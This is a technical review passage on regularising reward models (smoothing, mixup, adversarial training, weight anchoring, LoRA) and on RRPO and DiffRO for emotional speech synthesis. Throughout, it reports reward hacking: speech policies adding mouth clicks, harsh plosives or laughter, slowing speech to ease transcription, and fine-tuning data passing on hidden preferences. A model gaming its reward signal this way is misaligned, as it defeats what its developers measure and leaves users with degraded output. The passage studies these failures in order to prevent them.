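Some small changes should alter the score. Changing "take 5 mg" to "take 50 mg" adds one character and can make a correct answer dangerous. Adversarial training assumes that the right label stays the same within the chosen step, but inputs that are close in embedding space are not always close in meaning. Formal guarantees have the same problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common result. If that result leads by a large enough margin, no change within a calculated distance can overturn it, whether the change is harmless or important.

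*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) smooths scores within a single response by penalising differences between neighbouring tokens. This reduces noise because most tokens add little information. But a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and the paper acknowledges that the penalty may reduce accuracy at informative tokens.

Paraphrases pose the opposite problem because they change many words but keep the meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found instability under paraphrasing harder to repair than the effects of inserted patterns, probably because paraphrasing alters features that also carry the meaning. Training on paraphrases also gave the least protection in Tamber and colleagues' tests.

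Mixup assumes instead that labels change in a straight line between examples. Suppose surprised recordings lie halfway between sad and happy ones. A blend of sad and happy then lands among the surprised recordings but is labelled half sad and half happy. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a case in which mixup stops a model from fitting its original training data, but also proves that this does not happen under mild conditions. The distortion can be very small. In an example from *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), positive labels make up 25% of one group and 75% of another. If the groups are the same size, mixup moves the best prediction for the second group only from 75% to about 74.8%. Training too long with mixup can also worsen results on new data, according to *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*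 (2023).

The effect on accuracy varies even between similar models. In Tamber and colleagues' study, the combined training lowered average accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9% in the 3-billion-parameter reward model but raised it from 66.9% to 67.8% in the 8-billion-parameter one. In RRPO, adding adversarial training to the other two regularisers improved accuracy on one of three emotion test sets and slightly reduced it on the other two. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a known trade-off between generalisation and adversarial robustness.

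## Keeping the model close to its starting point

Anchoring limits how far fine-tuning can move a reward model from its starting weights or internal representations, whereas label smoothing, mixup and adversarial training change the labels or examples the model learns from. A few thousand labels cannot replace what the model learned from millions of examples, so that knowledge is worth protecting. But the same weights also contain the inherited biases, which most forms of anchoring protect too.

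### Ways to limit the change

The simplest method is to use a small learning rate and few epochs. Each step of gradient descent moves a weight by the learning rate times the gradient, so both choices limit the total movement. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) used a learning rate of 0.00001 for two epochs when training low-rank adapters. They used 0.000002 for one epoch when training all the weights, which they considered more prone to overfitting.

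Light training also limits how much of an error the labels can remove. Suppose each step removes a thousandth of the remaining error. One epoch on 10,000 labels in batches of 16 takes 625 steps and leaves 54% of the error. One epoch on 1,000 labels takes 63 steps and leaves 94%.

A developer can also freeze the network and train only the scoring head. This preserves the internal features exactly, but the head cannot use a distinction that those features lack. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, trained scoring layers on top of frozen Qwen language models. With a 1.8-billion-parameter model on a reading-comprehension test, choosing answers by score was correct 46.6% of the time, compared with 68.1% when choosing by the model's text probabilities. On a set of general language tasks, however, the scores did better than the probabilities.

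Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds to each frozen weight matrix W the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

The rank r is the number of columns in B and the number of rows in A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 32 means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA restricts the directions in which the matrix can change but does not directly limit the size of the change.

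The most explicit method adds a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

Here θ is the current weights, θ₀ is the starting weights, and β is the strength of the penalty. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) found this penalty useful in image networks even alongside early stopping, and recommends it as the standard baseline for fine-tuning. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović used it while training their own language model together with a scoring head. Ordinary weight decay, by contrast, pulls every weight towards zero, which can erase what the network learned in pretraining.

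### How much of an old error survives

A model with a single weight shows why the squared penalty also protects bias. Let w be the weight on apologies, w* the value that matches human judgement, and w₀ the inherited value. Suppose the loss on each of n labels rises with the square of the distance from w*, with curvature h. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$\frac{nh}{2}(w-w^*)^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}(w-w_0)^2$$

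At the minimum, the derivative is zero:

$$nh\,(w-w^*) + \beta\,(w-w_0) = 0$$

Solving for w gives the share of the old error that survives:

$$\frac{w-w^*}{w_0-w^*} = \frac{\beta}{nh+\beta}$$

With β = 500h, half of the error survives 500 labels, 33% survives 1,000, and about 5% survives 10,000.

The penalty for moving away from the starting weights applies equally to knowledge and bias, and so does weight decay. Suppose a reward model starts with a weight of 1.5 on correctness, which is right, and 1.5 on apologies, which should be zero. After training on 1,000 labels with the first penalty, the model still has 1.5 on correctness but also has 0.5 on apologies. Weight decay at the same strength removes the apology bonus completely but shrinks the weight on correctness to 1.0.

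### Where real networks differ

These percentages are only illustrative, and n includes only the labels that bear on the error. For the Bradley–Terry loss, the curvature from one pair is p(1 − p)d², where p is the predicted probability and d is the difference in the feature between the two outputs. If only ten of 1,000 pairs differ in whether the answers apologise, 98% of the error remains instead of 33%.

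A feature that never varies in the new data keeps its old weight even without a penalty. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a linear classifier. Each gradient descent update is a multiple of a training example, so training cannot change the classifier in directions the examples do not span, and any bias there remains however long training continues.

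The formula also sums the loss over all labels, but training software usually averages it. If a developer adds a fixed penalty to an average loss, the surviving share no longer depends on n and becomes β/(h + β). With β = 0.5h, a third of the error survives whether there are 1,000 labels or a million. For more data to remove more of the bias, the developer has to lower β as the dataset grows.

In a network with several layers, weight changes of the same size can have very different effects on the output. If a score is the product of two weights, 10 and 0.1, adding 0.1 to the first raises the score by 1%, while adding 0.1 to the second doubles it, even though the squared penalty is the same for both changes. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), which analyses simplified linear networks, finds that the relative scale of weights across layers affects how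 well a fine-tuned model generalises.

### Planted biases in image classifiers

Salman and colleagues tested the conflict directly in image classifiers by planting a bias. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and trained a network on the altered collection. They then fine-tuned the network on other image datasets and measured how often adding the square turned a correct classification into a wrong one.

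When the new data contained no yellow squares, the bias carried over whether training updated only the last layer or the whole network, though less with the whole network. When the square instead appeared equally on images from every class, the new data contradicted the bias. Training the whole network then removed the bias, but training only the last layer did not fully remove it.

The same happened with a more natural bias. A network had learned to associate men with old faces and women with young ones. It kept the association when the researchers retrained only its last layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women, leaving the underlying features frozen.

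Wang and Russakovsky (2023) report more optimistic results in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They also found that fine-tuned image models can inherit bias, but relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data corrected it, often with a negligible effect on performance. Both studies suggest that a small corrective set can work if it addresses the bias and the model is free to change. However, image classifiers learn from direct labels, while most reward models learn from comparisons, so reward models may need a different amount of data.

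### Preserving the language head

Yang and colleagues anchor the internal representations instead of the weights. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), which is unrelated to GRAM, keeps the language model's original output layer, or language head, alongside the scoring head. Both heads read the same internal numbers, and training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\tau \log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)\big)$$

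The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. In the second term, π is the probability that the language head gives to the preferred response, and τ is 0.1. Yang and colleagues set α to 0.01, or to 0.001 when the scoring head is a single linear layer. If the preferred response has a log-probability of −100, the text loss is about 10, which adds 0.1 to the total when α is 0.01. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, so the text loss has a modest but real influence.

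The text loss keeps the model's internal representations useful for generating text, which makes it harder for training to reduce them to whatever separates the preference pairs. Yang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that a randomly initialized scoring head can distort the representations below it early in training. This risk should be smaller in corrective fine-tuning, because the reward model already has a trained scoring head.

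GRM was compared with frozen and fully unfrozen reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The unfrozen models were trained with LoRA. Of the three benchmarks, only Unified-Feedback resembles the training data.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| | Unfrozen | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
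| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| | Unfrozen | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| | Unfrozen | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 8,000 pairs, unfreezing the network improved accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on HHH, which is consistent with the small set having distorted useful features. With 40,000 pairs, the unfrozen model beat the frozen one on every test. GRM did best throughout, and it lost less accuracy than the unfrozen model when the data was cut from 400,000 pairs to 40,000.

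Yang and colleagues also trained policies against these kinds of reward model, with no KL penalty, and measured quality with a larger reward model. The policies trained against ordinary reward models began to decline in quality early while their reward kept rising, whereas the quality of those trained against GRM rose with the reward. However, the larger model had also labelled the training pairs, so a policy that exploited one of its biases would have appeared to improve.

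### Mixed results in GRAM's comparison

*GRAM* tested freezing and the text loss on two Llama models, using reward models that score each response separately.

| Base model | Method | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No anchoring | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| | Frozen | 66.6% | 74.9% | 77.5% |
| | Text loss | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No anchoring | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
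| | Frozen | 63.0% | 70.5% | 67.5% |
| | Text loss | 65.6% | 71.2% | 72.4% |

Both methods helped the 8B model on unfamiliar data but hurt the 3B model on every test. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the text loss helped Yang and colleagues' 2B model. The training schedules also differed, and this may account for some of the disagreement. With 400,000 pairs, Yang and colleagues' settings give about 50,000 updates, while those in *GRAM* give about 1,600. A developer therefore cannot assume that a value of α that suits one model will suit another.

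For reward models that read two responses together and predict "A" or "B", the researchers froze only the embeddings, the numbers that first represent each token. RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.6% for the 8B model and fell from 78.8% to 76.8% for the 3B model. They suggest that the choice of which parameters to freeze matters, and that the embeddings may have been a poor choice for the smaller model. A policy trained against the 8B model with frozen embeddings beat the baseline system 8.01% of the time, compared with 6.75% without freezing.

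### A value gap after 630,000 preferences

Yang and colleagues measured accuracy and policy quality, as did *GRAM*, but both can improve while an inherited bias remains. Christian and colleagues provide the closest evidence on bias in anchored reward models. They found a wide value gap between public models built on Llama and Gemma. These were GRM models, which Yang and colleagues had trained first with the text loss on about 632,000 preferences and then without it on the Skywork data.

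Christian and colleagues consider it "conceivable" that GRM's regulariser helped to preserve the gap, but call for more targeted experiments. They did not compare against models trained on the same data without the text loss, so they cannot separate the regulariser's effect from the data's. The gap might have survived anyway, because ordinary preference pairs hardly address it. A direct test would be to train each base model on the same pairs with and without the text loss, and compare the gaps.

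GRM's design makes the explanation plausible. Both of its losses are averages, so the text loss keeps the same relative weight as the dataset grows. By contrast, with a fixed penalty of β = 500h on the summed loss, less than 0.1% of an error would remain after 630,000 relevant labels.

### Anchoring can strengthen a new bias

Anchoring does not reliably stop a model from learning biases in the new data either. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to love cats and had it write number sequences, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 25,800 of them. The copy named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they trained all its weights, and 87% of the time when they used LoRA with a rank of 1, the strongest restriction.

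Penalties on the size of the change to the model had a similar effect. With 10,000 sequences, a model trained with rank-256 LoRA barely acquired the preference without a penalty, but acquired it strongly with a well-tuned one. The researchers also used Direct Preference Optimization to train models on pairs selected from existing preference datasets to transmit a hidden preference for owls. Holding the model closer to its starting point again strengthened the transfer.

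Feng and colleagues suggest that a model needs only a simple change to learn a simple preference. A restricted model cannot easily memorise thousands of examples, so it fits them through the simple change they have in common. If annotators share a taste for confident answers, a restricted reward model might learn that taste from their labels in the same way.

The experiments used language models rather than reward models. The researchers reported each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so ordinary training may transfer less. They also cite an earlier study in which a KL penalty towards the original model kept harmful behaviour from spreading beyond the narrow task on which the model learned it. The effect of anchoring may therefore depend on the bias as well as the strength of the penalty.

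### Reducing the conflict

Extending the one-weight model to noisy labels shows why a single penalty for the whole network is a poor compromise. Suppose the labels alone would put the weight at w* plus a random error with variance c/n, and let b be the inherited error, w₀ − w*. If a share s of the inherited error survives, the expected squared error is

$$s^2 b^2 + (1-s)^2\,\frac{c}{n}$$

This is lowest when β = hc/b². A weight with ten times the inherited error therefore needs a penalty one hundred times weaker. If the starting value is already right, b is zero and the weight should not move.

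A developer cannot know b for every weight, but may know the direction of a particular bias from contrasting examples, like those used to remove one by projection. If **p** is that direction, scaled to length one, and **δ** is the change in the scoring head's weights, the penalty can treat the two parts of the change separately:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert \boldsymbol{\delta} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta})\,\mathbf{p} \rVert^2 + \frac{\beta_p}{2}\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta})^2$$

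With β = 500h and β_p = 10h, 1,000 relevant labels would remove about 99% of the error along **p**, while the rest of the head would stay firmly anchored. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* found no gain in accuracy from varying the penalty between weights according to an estimate of how much each one mattered to the original task. Such a penalty would protect a bias that mattered to that task, so this result is little evidence for or against loosening the penalty along a direction known to be biased.

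Loosening the penalty also makes overcorrection easier. Suppose a reward model starts with a length bonus of 1.5 points and trains on 1,000 pairs that differ only in length, all labelled against the longer answer. If h is 0.25, its value when the two answers score equally, the strong penalty stops training when the bonus has become a deduction of about 0.9 points. The loose penalty allows the deduction to reach about 4.2 points.

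Another option is to remove the bias first and anchor the model to the corrected version. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that a correction can survive later training. They trained a hate-speech classifier to rely less on the names of social groups, then fine-tuned it on new examples without further correction. On one test of how much false alarms varied between groups, where lower is better, it scored 10.0 and an uncorrected classifier scored 17.7. But freezing layers or penalising distance from the corrected model had mixed effects and sometimes increased bias.

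Averaging the old and new weights needs no change to training. If a developer gives the old weights a share m,

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = m\,\theta_0 + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

For a linear scoring head, averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, with a weight of m = 0.3 on the pretrained ones, restores 30% of any bias that fine-tuning had removed. It also reverses 30% of every other change, however strong the evidence for it, whereas a squared penalty holds back well-supported changes least. With averaging, though, a developer can try many values of m without retraining.

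Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how strongly to apply any of these methods. It is better to train at several strengths, measure both accuracy and skew, and choose from the models with acceptable accuracy the one whose skew is closest to the human rate. Each strength also needs its own learning rate. Feng and colleagues show that comparing LoRA ranks at the same learning rate can be misleading, because the lowest ranks barely learn without much larger steps.

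## The combined scheme tested on emotional speech synthesis

RRPO applies label smoothing, mixup and adversarial training together while fine-tuning a speech reward model. It does not penalise moving away from the starting weights, although its learning rate of 0.00001 is low. Wang and colleagues asked listeners to rate speech from a policy trained against the corrected reward model, and measured how well that reward model recognised emotions in human recordings. Both the ratings and the emotion recognition improved, but the experiments do not separate the effect of the regularisers from that of the human labels.

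### How DiffRO trains the speech model

The policy in these experiments is the language model in the speech system CosyVoice 2, which converts text into discrete speech tokens. A second model converts the tokens into a spectrogram, and a vocoder converts the spectrogram into a sound wave. Generating audio for every reward calculation takes a lot of computing power, so Gao and colleagues' method, Differentiable Reward Optimization (DiffRO), scores the tokens instead.

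Choosing a token normally blocks the gradient, because a tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the choice unchanged. DiffRO avoids this with a technique called Gumbel–Softmax, which adds random noise to the log-probability of each token and replaces the choice with a set of weights:

$$y_k = \frac{e^{(\log \pi_k + g_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(\log \pi_j + g_j)/T}}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy's probability for token k, $g_k$ is the noise, and T is a temperature. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise happens to be 0.1, 1.0 and −0.3. At T = 1, the weights are 0.36, 0.54 and 0.10. At T = 0.5, they are 0.31, 0.67 and 0.02, which is closer to a single choice. The weights change smoothly with the probabilities, so the chain rule gives the effect of each policy weight θ on the reward R:

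$$\nabla_\theta R = \frac{\partial R}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial \theta}$$

DiffRO can therefore compute, for every token, which change would raise the reward fastest. Wang and colleagues point out that this efficiency makes errors in the reward model more dangerous. If a click raises the happiness score, ordinary reinforcement learning might take a long time to discover this by trial and error, but DiffRO finds it quickly by following the gradient.

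DiffRO also has a KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues weighted at 0.1 in their experiments. Du and colleagues calculate the penalty at every position over all possible tokens, rather than once for the whole sequence.

### Reward hacking in synthesised speech

When a reward model scores tokens instead of audio, a policy can change its score while hardly changing what a listener would hear. Gao and colleagues trained a policy to produce speech at a chosen quality level on a five-level scale. With a target of 2, the reward model's rating of the tokens fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but a separate quality model's rating of the finished audio fell only from 3.84 to 3.77. The audio changed little because the later stages, which turn tokens into audio, had been trained on clean audio and removed most of the noise.

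Training for emotion had more audible effects. Gao and colleagues found that the policy learned to add laughter, sobs and breaths, even though this stage used no recordings labelled with emotions. They count this as a gain in expressiveness. The mouth clicks and harsh plosives that Wang and colleagues heard probably arose in the same way, since the policy adds any sound that raises the emotion score, whether or not it improves the speech. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the clicks occurred or how much they raised the reward.

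Du and colleagues describe a milder "hacking" problem in CosyVoice 3, the next version of the system. DiffRO made pronunciation more accurate but the voice slightly less like the target speaker's. For the larger model, speaker similarity on an English test fell from 0.720 to 0.695. Adding a reward for emotion could also make pronunciation worse.

Other shortcuts appeared when the reward came from a speech recogniser. In *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) note that policies tend to slow their speech because slower speech is easier to transcribe. A reward for staying close to the median length of several attempts prevented this. They also combined DiffRO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same text and makes the above-average ones more likely. Some samples repeated tokens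 and never stopped, and applying DiffRO's gradient to these harmed performance. The English word error rate rose from 6.07% before training to 6.24%, but fell to 5.40% when DiffRO used only the above-average samples.

### RRPO's data and loss

Wang and colleagues used 10,000 Mandarin recordings by one male speaker. People had labelled each recording as angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful. The paper does not report how many people labelled each recording or how often they agreed.

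The total loss combines the label-smoothed loss on a mixed recording, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emo}}$, with the adversarial loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ser}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{emo}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The settings are ε = 0.1 for smoothing, $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ = 0.5 for the adversarial shift of the embedding, and α = 0.5.

For example, a happy recording mixed with a little sad speech might have a target of 88.7% happy, 5.3% sad and 2% for each of the other emotions. If the model predicts 85%, 6% and 3% each, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emo}}$ is 0.50. If the shift changes the prediction to 70%, 15% and 5% each, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is 0.60 and the total is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80. Even a perfect prediction would leave $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emo}}$ at about 0.50 because the target is uncertain. Further training can therefore barely reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emo}}$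 and mainly makes the model's prediction more resistant to the shift.

The policy's reward is the negative of this loss. As the probability of "happy" rises from 92% to 99.9%, DiffRO's log-probability reward rises from −0.083 to −0.001, while the smoothed part of RRPO's reward falls. RRPO therefore changes both the reward model and the formula that turns its predictions into a reward, which complicates the comparison with DiffRO. Using the new formula with the old reward model might provide some of the benefit without any human labels, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

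### The listening test

Wang and colleagues compared four systems: CosyVoice 2 without further training, CosyVoice 2 after supervised fine-tuning on the emotional recordings, and two policies, one trained with DiffRO and one with RRPO. Each system read ten new texts for each of the five emotions, producing 50 utterances. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated the utterances from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, for emotional expressiveness and for naturalness. The table gives average ratings with 95% intervals.

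| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

RRPO has the highest average on both measures. Several intervals overlap, but that does not rule out a real difference, so estimating the difference directly is better. If the ratings of two systems are independent, the margin on the difference between their averages is the square root of the sum of their squared margins.

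| Comparison | Difference in emotion | Difference in naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| RRPO minus DiffRO | +0.13 ± 0.14 | +0.20 ± 0.16 |
| RRPO minus supervised fine-tuning | +0.26 ± 0.10 | +0.09 ± 0.11 |
| DiffRO minus supervised fine-tuning | +0.13 ± 0.13 | −0.11 ± 0.15 |
| DiffRO minus CosyVoice 2 | +0.38 ± 0.14 | −0.04 ± 0.14 |

By this estimate, RRPO sounds more natural than DiffRO and more emotional than supervised fine-tuning. The test does not establish that RRPO sounds more natural than supervised fine-tuning. If the same listeners rated all four systems, comparing each listener's own ratings could have given narrower margins.

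If every listener rated every utterance, the intervals are too wide to have been calculated from all 1,000 ratings per system as independent values. A margin of 0.13 would then require a standard deviation of about 2.1, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues probably used fewer values, such as one average per listener, which would be reasonable because one person's ratings are not independent of each other.

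The evidence for reward hacking is weaker than the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues infer it from DiffRO's naturalness score, which they call substantially lower than the score for supervised fine-tuning. The difference is 0.11 points, with a margin of 0.15. They also don't say whether DiffRO training started from the fine-tuned system or the original CosyVoice 2. If it started from the original, naturalness fell by only 0.04 points. The clicks they heard are more direct evidence of hacking than these averages.

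### The emotion recognition test

Wang and colleagues also tested the reward model on three public collections of emotional speech: IEMOCAP in English, and MER2023 and ESD in Mandarin. They added the regularisers one at a time, so each row of the table includes the regularisers from the rows above it.

| Reward model | IEMOCAP | MER2023 | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRO baseline | 66.0% | 50.9% | 64.4% |
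| + label smoothing | 66.8% | 51.4% | 72.8% |
| + mixup | 69.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| + adversarial training (full RRPO) | 68.0% | 54.8% | 81.7% |

Mixup produced the largest gain on both ESD and IEMOCAP. Its 9.5-point gain on ESD far exceeds the half point that the companion paper found for similar mixing, possibly because RRPO's training set has only one speaker, so mixup may help the model more with unfamiliar voices.

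Adversarial training raised accuracy on MER2023 by 2.1 points but lowered it by 1.1 on IEMOCAP and 0.6 on ESD. Wang and colleagues conclude that it helps most with difficult data. They report no margins of error or repeated runs. Researchers often use about 5,500 recordings from IEMOCAP. With that sample size, an accuracy of 68% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the smaller changes in the table may be noise. The order of the steps could also matter, since they tested adversarial training only when added to the other two regularisers.

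The collections' labels also differ from those in RRPO's training set. The version of IEMOCAP used in a 2026 study of synthesised speech includes neutral recordings, but RRPO's five emotions do not include "neutral". Wang and colleagues do not explain how they scored neutral recordings.

### Human labels or label smoothing?

Testing hybrid regularisation requires comparing models fine-tuned on the 10,000 recordings with and without the regularisers. The table appears to lack the model fine-tuned without them.

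The baseline scored 66.0% on IEMOCAP, the same score that Gao and colleagues reported for their original reward model, which had learned emotions only from pseudo-labels. Training on 10,000 human labels would probably have changed the score at least slightly. If every tenth of a point within 2 points of the original score were equally likely, the chance of getting 66.0% again would be about 1 in 41. Gao and Du, who developed DiffRO, also co-wrote the RRPO paper, so the team had access to the original reward model.

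The wording of the RRPO paper also suggests, but does not establish, that the baseline did not receive corrective fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues mention this fine-tuning only as part of their own scheme, which they describe as correcting the weaknesses of "the baseline RM" (reward model). However, they call the table an ablation of the regularisers, which could imply that only the regularisers differ between rows. They also write that using one dataset keeps the objective consistent across all models and methods.

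Accuracy on ESD rose by 8.4 points between the baseline and the row with label smoothing. In *GRAM*'s comparisons of models with and without smoothing, accuracy usually changed by less than 2 points. Training on human-labelled Mandarin speech is a more likely cause than smoothing of such a large gain on another Mandarin collection.

If the baseline is the original model, the row with label smoothing combines the effects of smoothing and the human labels. The comparisons showing gains from mixup and adversarial training are still fair, because all the models in those rows had trained on the same recordings. But the table doesn't show whether fine-tuning without regularisation would have overfitted or introduced new biases, which the regularisers are supposed to prevent.

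The listening test has the same gap, because it includes only the complete RRPO system. Adding a policy trained against a reward model fine-tuned on the human labels without regularisation would have shown how much the regularisers add. Training that policy would have required no new data.

### One speaker and one dataset

Wang and colleagues used the same 10,000 recordings for supervised fine-tuning of the policy, for correcting the reward model, and for the later policy training. Suppose the speaker always takes a short breath before an angry sentence. Supervised fine-tuning can teach the policy to reproduce the breath, and corrective fine-tuning can teach the reward model to treat it as a sign of anger. Policy training would then reward the breath, and listeners might not notice a problem because this speaker does breathe that way, though the same breath might sound out of place with another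 speaker.

The listening test used new texts, so the policies could not do well by repeating memorised sentences. But Wang and colleagues report no listening test with another speaker's voice, so it is unknown whether the reward model would work as well for a woman, a child or a man with a different speaking style.

They give two reasons for using a single dataset. It keeps the objective the same for all the methods, and they argue that the regularisers and the pretrained model's "strong priors" reduce the risk of overfitting. Giving every method the same data makes the comparison fairer, but it does not remove quirks that the reward model and the policy have both learned. Relying on the regularisers assumes what the experiment is supposed to test. The pretrained model is a better reason for confidence, since it had already been trained on 13,000 hours of varied speech, but it also contains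 the errors that the fine-tuning is meant to correct.

The cross-lingual result is Wang and colleagues' best evidence against overfitting. They fine-tuned the reward model only on Mandarin, yet its accuracy on English rose from 66.0% to 68.0%. A model that had only memorised one man's habits would be unlikely to improve on other people speaking another language. Wang and colleagues also infer that the model learned features of emotion that do not depend on language. A 2-point gain is modest support for that, especially as the published reference model in Gao and colleagues' comparison scored 72.8%.

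### Does recognising emotion prevent hacking?

Wang and colleagues use recognition accuracy as an indirect measure of resistance to reward hacking. They argue that a reward model that works on varied recordings has probably learned what emotions sound like, and should therefore be harder to exploit. But all three collections contain human speech, and the reward model has to score the synthesised speech that a policy produces.

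Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, found that a model's accuracy at recognising emotion in human speech is a poor guide to its accuracy on synthesised speech. They trained emotion2vec, the model that supplied the emotion pseudo-labels for DiffRO, on human recordings. They then transcribed recordings from two collections, IEMOCAP and TESS, synthesised the same sentences, and had people remove any that did not clearly express the intended emotion. Accuracy fell from 71.3% on human speech to 49.6% on synthesised speech for IEMOCAP, and from 99.6% to 15.3% for TESS.

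The main cause was the language model, the stage that DiffRO trains. When Ge and colleagues converted human TESS recordings into tokens and back into audio with CosyVoice 2, the recogniser's accuracy was 84.1%, against 83.9% on the originals. When the language model generated the tokens from text, accuracy fell to 34.6%, even with the original recording as a guide to the voice. Removing recordings with weak emotion raised it only to about 50%. The language model's tokens evidently differ from those of human speech in ways that confuse the recogniser but not a listener.

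Adding synthesised speech to the training data helped only with similar synthesised speech. Accuracy averaged 88.7% on speech like that in the training set, but was 32.8% and 49.4% on two unfamiliar sets. Ge and colleagues also tried domain-adversarial training, which discourages a model from using features that reveal whether speech is synthetic. It raised accuracy on the first unfamiliar set to between 41% and 51%, but did not reliably improve it on the second. RRPO's adversarial training is a different method, and they did not test RRPO's reward model, which may do better.

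The results make the listening test much stronger evidence for RRPO than the recognition table is. A more direct test of the reward model would add clicks and harsh plosives to otherwise identical token sequences and measure how much they raise the reward before and after corrective fine-tuning.

### Later work on speech rewards

No independent group appears to have published a replication of RRPO. Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *HPRO* but do not test it. They note that the official DiffRO code is not public, so they compare their own method with a simulated version of DiffRO.

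Nie and colleagues argue that a more reliable reward model leaves two problems unsolved. Emotion and words share the same tokens, so strengthening the emotion can damage the words. A single score for a whole sentence also gives the policy little guidance about which moments to change. Their reward model therefore separates the tokens into content and style, and training adds rewards for short frames, then for words, and finally for the sentence.

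| Training | Word error rate | Similarity to target emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.42% | 0.641 |
| All rewards | 4.02% | 0.672 |
| Simulated DiffRO | 4.35% | 0.662 |
| No rewards for content | 13.61% | 0.584 |
| No rewards for emotion | 3.80% | 0.637 |

Without content rewards, the policy's speech became much harder to understand and conveyed emotion less accurately. But the simulated version of DiffRO, which kept a reward for accurate words and a KL penalty, did better than supervised fine-tuning on both measures. In this setting, sentence-level rewards did not lead to obvious reward hacking. The simulation also used the new reward model with separate content and style tokens, so it may have been less prone to hacking than the original DiffRO. The RRPO paper does not state whether DiffRO's pronunciation reward was kept and does not measure word errors, so the studies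 are hard to compare.

Several other systems limit the damage by restricting which outputs can earn reward, rather than correcting the reward model. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) describes setting the reward to zero when transcription errors exceed a threshold, to prevent "expressive gibberish". *Sequential Trajectories and Simultaneous Blending* (2026) combines emotion rewards with a reward for intelligibility and gives degenerate outputs no reward. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) applies DiffRO only to outputs that score at least as well as their group's average. These rules catch unintelligible or broken speech, but an output with a mouth click could still earn reward if every word is clear.

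Adding more rewards can create conflicts between them. *FlexiVoice* (2026) reports that a reward for emotion conflicted with one for sounding like the reference speaker, because the measure of speaker similarity also responded to pitch and emotion. The developers replaced the similarity reward with a speaker-verification reward.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image generation, presents a way to make a reward model more robust without new labels. Like RRPO, it treats reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack. It perturbs the images and the reward model's weights to obtain gradients from a smoother version of the reward, and does not retrain the reward model. Comparing RRPO with such a method would help show how much the human labels contribute.

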